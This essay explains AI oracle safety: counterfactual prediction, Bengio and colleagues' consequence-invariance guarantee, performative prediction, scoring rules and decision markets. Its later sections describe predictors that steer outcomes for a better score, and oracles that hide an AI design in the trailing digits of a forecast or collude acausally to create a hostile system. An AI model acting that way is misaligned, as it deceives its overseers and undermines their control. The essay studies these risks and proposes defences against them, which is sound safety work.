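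Treating answers as interventions also makes later records more useful. If the next dataset records the released forecast along with the profit, a predictor that has learned how forecasts affect profits can work out what the profit would have been if no one had read the forecast. Without a record of the forecast, it might mistake a profit of 7.8 that the forecast had raised for the profit without its influence.

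### Training without rewards for consequences

The dataset is fixed mainly so that the predictor can't gain anything by influencing the world. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that favours a predictor because of what its answers cause after release. Developers may not choose between saved versions of a predictor by their accuracy in use, because a version that made the world easier to predict could be chosen for that reason.

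They also define a formal property called consequence-invariance. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer to a question stays the same under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails for every future coin toss.

In one example, a point moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces a probability that the next step will be to the right, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A predictor steering the point to position 5 would announce 75% whenever the point was left of 5 and 25% whenever it was right of 5. It would announce 75% at both 3 and −3.

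Swapping left and right turns position 3 into −3, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at 3 must announce 25% at −3. It therefore can't steer towards 5 from both sides. But it could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves that goal unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's language can express.

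Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant. But training produces only an approximation of it, so their main theorem concerns the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. At any point in training,

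P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

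The proof only multiplies the two limits within each group and adds up the groups. The argument for safety therefore depends on R and C being small, which Bengio and colleagues defend informally. They expect serious harm to require many coordinated mistakes, and they see no reason for training to select for that pattern if training never rewards consequences. In their example, serious harm requires a chatbot's guardrail to miss 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20000.

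This number is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. Whether they are matters a great deal, however. If one predictor in a thousand underestimated the dangers of emotional dependence in general, it could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and R would be at least about one in a thousand in some group.

Measuring R directly would also be difficult, because practically no randomly initialised network has an error as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

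| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| C and R are small | Informal arguments |
| The trained predictor comes close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The guardrail keeps total harm within the limit when it uses the ideal posterior | Assumed |
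| Past and future share mechanisms | Required by the design |
| The design works in a trained system | Not tested |

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and leave empirical tests to future work. They also haven't specified an algorithm for separating facts from claims. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it doesn't cover harm that the dataset gives no reason to expect. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or deliberate misuse.

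Unlike random withholding, a fixed dataset gives developers no direct measurement of the future unread world. The predictor has to infer that world from mechanisms learned elsewhere.

### From small cases to answers that everybody reads

Toy cases are useful only if people react to important answers the same way they react to unimportant ones. Suppose developers show a profit forecast to between 1% and 5% of a company's investors, and find that profit rises by 0.02 for each additional percentage point of investors who read it. They want to know what will happen if everybody reads the forecast.

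Two mechanisms fit these results. In one, the effect stays proportional, so the profit rises by 2 when all investors read the forecast. In the other, lenders start to react once 20% of investors have read it, and every further percentage point adds 0.15. The profit then rises by 0.4 + 80 × 0.15 = 12.4.

Both mechanisms predict the same results for every trial with up to 5% of investors, so by Bayes' rule such trials can't change their relative probability. If the prior gave the proportional mechanism 90% and the other 10%, those are still their probabilities after a thousand trials. The expected rise is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12.4 = 3.04, where the weights 0.9 and 0.1 come entirely from the prior.

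This favours the Bayesian approach, because an honest predictor would report its uncertainty and a cautious guardrail could withhold the forecast. An ordinary network trained on the same trials might give 2 with high confidence. But the honest predictor's answer is only as good as its prior probability for the second mechanism, and a practical approximation might leave that mechanism out entirely.

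The requirement of shared mechanisms is most plausibly met in physics and in the behaviour of individual people. Carbon dioxide will warm the atmosphere in 2070 by the same process as in 1970, and an investor who reads a gloomy forecast may react much as investors did before. The requirement is less plausibly met for whole societies, because no past event corresponds to every government following the same AI system's climate policy. The predictor would have to work out the result from the behaviour of millions of people who also react to each other, which raises the same difficulties as computing an unread world from a causal model.

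Past records contain some influential forecasts, such as credit ratings, election polls and central banks' predictions, which can teach a predictor more about large effects than a trading game could. As Hubinger and colleagues note, the records probably also include people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions. A predictor may learn from these records how to anticipate its own influence, but they don't determine whether it should do so when it answers.

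Trust in the predictor may also change how people react to its forecasts. Participants in a small trial have little reason to rely on an unfamiliar system, but investors might follow its forecasts closely after years of accurate ones. Developers would then be using reactions from the trial to predict reactions to a much better-known system.

Developers could instead increase the audience gradually, from 1% of investors to 5%, 20% and 50%, and compare the predicted reaction with the actual one at each stage. In the example, the predictor's error would become obvious at 50%, where the profit rises by 4.9 instead of 1. This is reasonable for forecasts of quarterly profits, since they can go back to a smaller audience if the reaction is worse than expected. With climate policy, each stage would take decades to evaluate, and governments might not be able to reverse the effects.

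## What an answer about the unread world is worth once people read it

Suppose developers could get a perfect counterfactual label for every question, however distant its outcome. A predictor trained on these labels would answer f, the outcome if nobody reads the answer. Once people read it, the outcome is F(f), so the answer misses what actually happens by

F(f) − f

The difference between the unread world and the world readers will live in is the answer's effect on the outcome, so the more an answer changes, the worse it describes the readers' world. That difference is close to zero for rain, and 1.8 for the company that would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. Governments ask about climate policy in order to change laws and industries, so even a perfect description of the unread world in 2076 could be wrong about the energy prices and laws they will have.

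### A dam and a bridge

Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance that a dam will fail this winter if nobody reads the answer. Engineers read it and repair the dam for $1 million, and the dam holds. The answer didn't match the actual winter, but this did no harm, because the engineers needed to know what would happen without a repair. If a failure would cost $100 million, a 90% chance of one justified the repair. Predicting the actual outcome would be difficult here, because a warning would prompt the repair and so turn out wrong, while a prediction that the dam would hold would leave it unrepaired and likely to fail.

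An answer that is correct about the unread world can mislead the drivers who read it. Suppose 1,500 drivers cross a river every morning. The tunnel always takes 40 minutes, and the bridge takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers who use it. On a normal day 500 drivers use the bridge, so the predictor correctly answers that the bridge will take 30 minutes if nobody reads the answer. All 1,500 drivers read this and choose the bridge, which then takes 50 minutes. If only one driver had read the answer, that driver would have saved ten minutes by switching from the tunnel to the bridge.

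The engineers used the answer to decide whether to prevent an outcome, while the drivers took it to describe the traffic they would meet after everyone else had read it too.

Investors can try to correct for the difference by comparing old forecasts with profits. They would notice that profits are 1.3 times the forecast, and would expect 7.8 when the forecast is 6. But if they all react to 7.8 as they would to a published forecast of 7.8, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. A correction that everybody makes starts the same feedback as training on the actual profits.

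### Predicting what actually happens

Developers could accept the feedback and look for an answer that stays right after people have read it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the theory of this approach. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point Z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

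PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on data from D(θ), the distribution that this model brought about, so retraining it on that data gives the same model again.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two differ. A coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%.

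| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (right if forecasts had no influence) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Only the stable forecast is accurate. The optimal one exaggerates, because this makes the coin more predictable.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that this framework does not include a world where nobody uses the model, and that a predictor of that world does not minimise performative risk. If the company's profits have the same variance at every forecast, a forecast of 10.5 is both stable and optimal, and a forecast of 6 has an expected squared error 3.24 higher.

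### Following the retraining

When developers retrain the company's predictor on actual profits, each new forecast is still 4.2 plus 0.6 times the previous one. The slope, 0.6, is how much profit changes for each unit of change in the forecast. The table compares this slope with a slope of 1.2.

| Times retrained | Forecast, slope 0.6 | Forecast, slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
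| 2 | 8.88 | 17.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 25.66 |
| 4 | 9.92 | 34.99 |

At a slope of 0.6, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point of 10.5 by 0.6. After eight rounds, or two years of quarterly results, the forecast is within 0.1 of the fixed point. At a slope of 1.2, there is still a fixed point, at a loss of 21, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2, so the forecasts move away. Real investors would stop reacting so strongly at some point, but the equation doesn't include that limit.

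Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let s be the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ the loss's minimum curvature. If s < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is s < 1. If the condition fails, or if the loss isn't smooth or curved enough, retraining may never converge. In their example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, as with the epidemic that governments prevent if they expect it. No forecast is stable, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

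Later work relaxes these conditions. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes convergence results for models in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions, and for generative models that learn partly from their own output, if that part is small enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes furthest by proving that low regret leads to performative stability without the usual limits on how strongly people react. An algorithm has low regret if its average loss is close to that of the best fixed choice on the same data.

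A predictor can have low regret even if its forecasts are always on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose it alternates between a 49% and a 51% chance of an epidemic. Governments do nothing after the lower forecast, so the epidemic comes, and they prevent it after the higher one. The predictor's average squared error is 0.26, only slightly worse than the 0.25 that the best fixed forecast, 50%, would have had on the same record.

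### Accurate forecasts of a safe bank and a ruined one

Even when accurate forecasts exist, we can't identify the harmless one by accuracy alone. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, where the published chance of a run affects the actual chance, three different forecasts would each be accurate if published.

| Accurate forecast of a run | Slope at that forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
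| 10% | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 1.225 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% that the bank will fail are equally accurate and get equal scores, but the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Retraining moves the forecast away from 60%, because a small change in the forecast there causes a larger change in the bank's chance of failing. The forecast ends at 10% if it started at 59%, and at 90% if it started at 61%, so a small initial error determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

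The harmful forecast can also get the better score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an accurate forecast lies between other accurate forecasts, at least one of the others has a higher expected score. Extreme forecasts therefore tend to do better under proper scores. If the highest accurate forecast of a run were 95% instead of 90%, its expected squared error would be 0.048, about half that of the 10% forecast.

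When people read a forecast and act on it, more than one forecast can turn out to be accurate. Somebody then has to choose among them on grounds other than accuracy, which is why Bengio and colleagues' design leaves that choice to separate software. A counterfactual predictor avoids the choice because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and that situation has only one expected outcome.

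### Changing the scoring rule

In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which isn't even accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are only two possible outcomes and developers know a limit on the slope, special scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as developers like.

However, these rules penalise some mistakes far more heavily than others. With a slope of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalises a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as one near 1/2. A network trained with it might hardly learn to predict probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has a similar imbalance.

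With three or more outcomes, such as a bank surviving, failing or being sold, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under a form of squared error. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured across all five outcomes. The simulated reactions were simple and linear, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of the error with real readers.

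Retraining doesn't optimise for influence, and neither does a prediction market if each trader is too small to move the price enough to profit from the public's reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a market ends up near an accurate forecast, but that could again be the 90% forecast.

### Separate forecasts for each action

When the outcome depends on which action people choose, we can ask what would happen under each action. In a decision market, traders bet on the outcome of every option, and a decision maker then chooses an option. Only bets on the chosen option can be settled, which gives traders a reason to influence the choice.

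*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes an example by Othman and Sandholm. A project has a 50% chance of success under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B, and an expert's score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. An honest expert leads the decision maker to choose A, for an expected score of −0.69. If the expert claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

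Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule avoids this if there is one expert, the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, and the rule treats all outcomes alike. A rule that rewarded success directly could avoid it, but developers would have to specify exactly how good every outcome is.

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the decision maker sometimes acts at random, and every plan must have some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. The decision maker divides the resulting score by π, the probability of choosing that plan, so each plan's expected contribution to the score no longer depends on how likely it is to be chosen. In the example, honesty then has an expected total of −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25, and the lie about plan A has −0.92 − 0.56 = −1.48.

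This resembles random withholding, except that people give up control of their actions instead of the chance to read an answer. As Hudson points out, few people could commit to a very bad action even with a small probability, and the method needs more training data as that probability gets smaller. For example, a government would have to run a real risk of adopting the worst climate policy on its list.

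### Two predictors in competition

Hudson replaces the random actions with a second predictor. Both predictors forecast the outcome of every action, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. The decision maker takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, then chooses the action with the best one.

Suppose both predictors claim that plan A has a 20% chance and correctly give plan B 25%. The decision maker chooses B, and both score 0. Either could do better by telling the truth about A. The decision maker would then choose A, and the honest predictor would score −0.69 − (−0.92) = 0.22. Making the world more predictable doesn't help either predictor, because it raises the accuracy of both and leaves the difference unchanged.

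Hudson proves that the decision maker then always takes the best action if both predictors know the true probabilities and each responds as well as possible to the other. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum scores achieve this. Competition also reduces the need for random actions, because a decision maker who wants honest forecasts for the rejected options has to randomise only over those that would be acceptable anyway.

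Hudson tested the method on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded the predictor for influencing the choice. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network also removed manipulation that the network had already learned. Nobody has shown that the method works with real decisions, and it doesn't penalize either predictor for a mistake they both make.

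A description of an action may also leave too much unspecified. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant to visit without specifying the meal. A prediction that she won't enjoy her lunch may lead her to order something cheap, which she then doesn't enjoy. "Introduce a carbon tax" leaves far more unspecified, including how investors would react to the published forecast. Competition doesn't shorten the wait, because somebody still has to observe how the chosen policy turns out.

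### Questions with a short list of answers

People do read the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. With 32 answers on the list, the choice conveys only five bits, which leaves little room for persuasion.

For example, users might ask which of several companies' shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen one, so the best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Because the answer is published before the outcome is settled, the predictor can still benefit from a self-fulfilling choice.

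Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Suppose the list of possible answers includes a blank one. A question is top answer preserving if the same answer on the list would deserve the highest expected reward whether the predictor gives the blank answer or its real one. A low-bandwidth oracle and a counterfactual oracle give the same answer to such a question.

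Suppose two companies' shares would rise by 10% and 8% if nobody read the predictor's answer, and naming a company adds 1 point to its rise. The first company rises more whichever one the predictor names. If naming a company adds 4 points, the predictor can name either and be right, so its answer decides the result. The property therefore requires the answer's effect to be smaller than the best option's lead. A choice between the bridge and the tunnel lacks the property for the opposite reason, because naming the bridge makes the tunnel faster.

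Splitting a long answer between several predictors weakens the protection. Two predictors with five bits each can together give 1,024 different answers, and a combination may be dangerous even if every part is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting only if the operators can score and shut down one predictor before they start the next. A list of ten climate policies would be safe to read, but the policies may have very different consequences, and the question is useful only if governments act on the answer. Finding out whether the answer was right still takes fifty years.

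### Messages from a hostile unread world

The counterfactual design is supposed to be safe because nobody in the unread world can be influenced by the answer. But somebody in that world might want to influence the people who do read it. This objection came up in the discussion around Armstrong's 2019 contest, and it requires six premises:

1. In the unread world, a hostile agent, such as an AI system that people no longer control, gains power before the scorer records the label.
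2. The agent can set the label, or write the text that users asked the predictor to forecast.
3. It is willing to use this power to affect a different course of events, in which people read the answer.
4. The predictor correctly foresees what the agent will do.
5. The answer has enough room for a harmful message.
6. Some readers do what the message recommends, for instance by building the agent earlier than anyone otherwise would.

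If all six hold, the most accurate answer contains the message. An accurate forecast of a hostile text is also a hostile text, so the predictor doesn't have to be hostile or seek rewards. Several contest entries would have been exposed to this risk because they asked for reports that people would write if the answer stayed hidden.

The chance that a hostile agent appears in time depends heavily on the horizon. If we assume, for illustration, a 0.1% chance each year, the chance is 0.025% within a quarter and 4.9% within fifty years. Wei Dai adds a version of this risk that needs no such agent on Earth. A predictor might conclude that it is probably inside a simulation whose owners will at some point change its training signal, and so give answers that serve those owners. This could happen even if no simulation exists, because it depends only on the predictor's beliefs.

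It is less clear that the agent would be willing to help. It would have to give something up in its own world for a benefit in a world that, from its point of view, never happened. Decision theorists call this problem counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent should make the sacrifice. An agent that cares only about its own world would refuse, but one that weighs both worlds by how likely they were before the draw would find the trade attractive, especially when withholding is rare. If answers are withheld 1% of the time, it would accept a loss of up to 99 units for each unit it gained in the read world.

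The form of the answer also matters, because a predictor scored by squared error averages over the possible labels, weighted by their probability. Suppose the true label would be 6 and there is a 4.9% chance that a hostile agent sets it instead. A false label of about 26 then raises the answer by 1, and a larger one raises it more. If the scorer rejects labels outside the range from 0 to 25, the agent can raise the answer by at most 0.93. For a quarterly forecast with a 0.025% chance of interference, the agent can raise it by less than 0.005 with the same limits.

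Long texts are harder to protect. One contest entry suggested asking for a probability distribution over the messages people would write, and never reading the messages directly. If ten messages out of a hundred came from a hostile agent, a reader who drew one at random would have a 10% chance of getting a hostile one, which is no higher than the chance of a hostile takeover in that world. To do better, the entry proposed differential privacy, which adds randomness to a summary so that no single message can affect it much. If each message can change the probability of any result by at most 1%, ten hostile messages can change it by about 10%. The method would work for counting how many messages sound panicked, but another participant objected that it seemed to rule out many desirable uses, including all of their own entries.

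### Chains of predictors

Short horizons offer less protection if people in one predictor's unread world still read other predictors' answers, which is another form of interference. Suppose a hostile agent would appear in 2050, and each predictor looks ten years ahead. A predictor consulted in 2041 could pass on a message from the agent that leads people to build it that year. The agent would then exist within the horizon of a predictor consulted in 2032, and so on back to the present.

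The participants suggested several ways to break the chain. Operators could define the unread world as one where people read no answers from any predictor with an overlapping horizon. They could agree on a date that no horizon crosses, which would protect everyone before it. Or they could shut a predictor down without reward whenever a takeover seems near, so the hostile agent would have to seize the shutdown system first. The shutdown rule would discourage a predictor that seeks rewards, but it would not stop an honest one from repeating a planted text.

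Another suggestion was to stop using all predictors whenever the operators withhold an answer, for as long as that question's horizon. With 20 ten-year questions a year and a 1% chance of withholding each answer, people would use predictors for five years on average, then go without them for ten. Using a single random draw to decide whether to withhold all of a year's answers would make the periods without predictors rare, but the batches of labels would be just as rare.

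A chain can only make a hostile agent appear sooner than it would have anyway, but *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how predictors might create one. Armstrong imagines two counterfactual oracles, each of which includes in its answer a design for an AI system that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. The two cannot send each other messages, but each may expect the other to reason the same way. Low-bandwidth oracles could do the same by each contributing a small part of the design. Armstrong adds that whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, what they are rewarded for and what precautions people take.

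The design could be hidden with very little loss of accuracy. If a profit forecast has 1,000 decimal places, the last 990 can hold about 400 characters of text while barely changing the squared error. Rounding the forecast to a whole number removes that text without removing anything investors could use. This fix doesn't work for a climate policy plan, which has to be long to be useful.

A comment under the post points out that a single shared draw wouldn't rule out such cooperation either, because a predictor may not know that it is the only one. Another comment describes a version without bargaining. One predictor forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without its own answer but with the other's. If both answers contain the design of the same hostile system, and that system would arrange prices and harvests to reproduce its own design, both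 forecasts are correct. The proposed remedy is for each predictor to assume that every predictor like it stays silent, but it would first have to recognise which systems count as like it.
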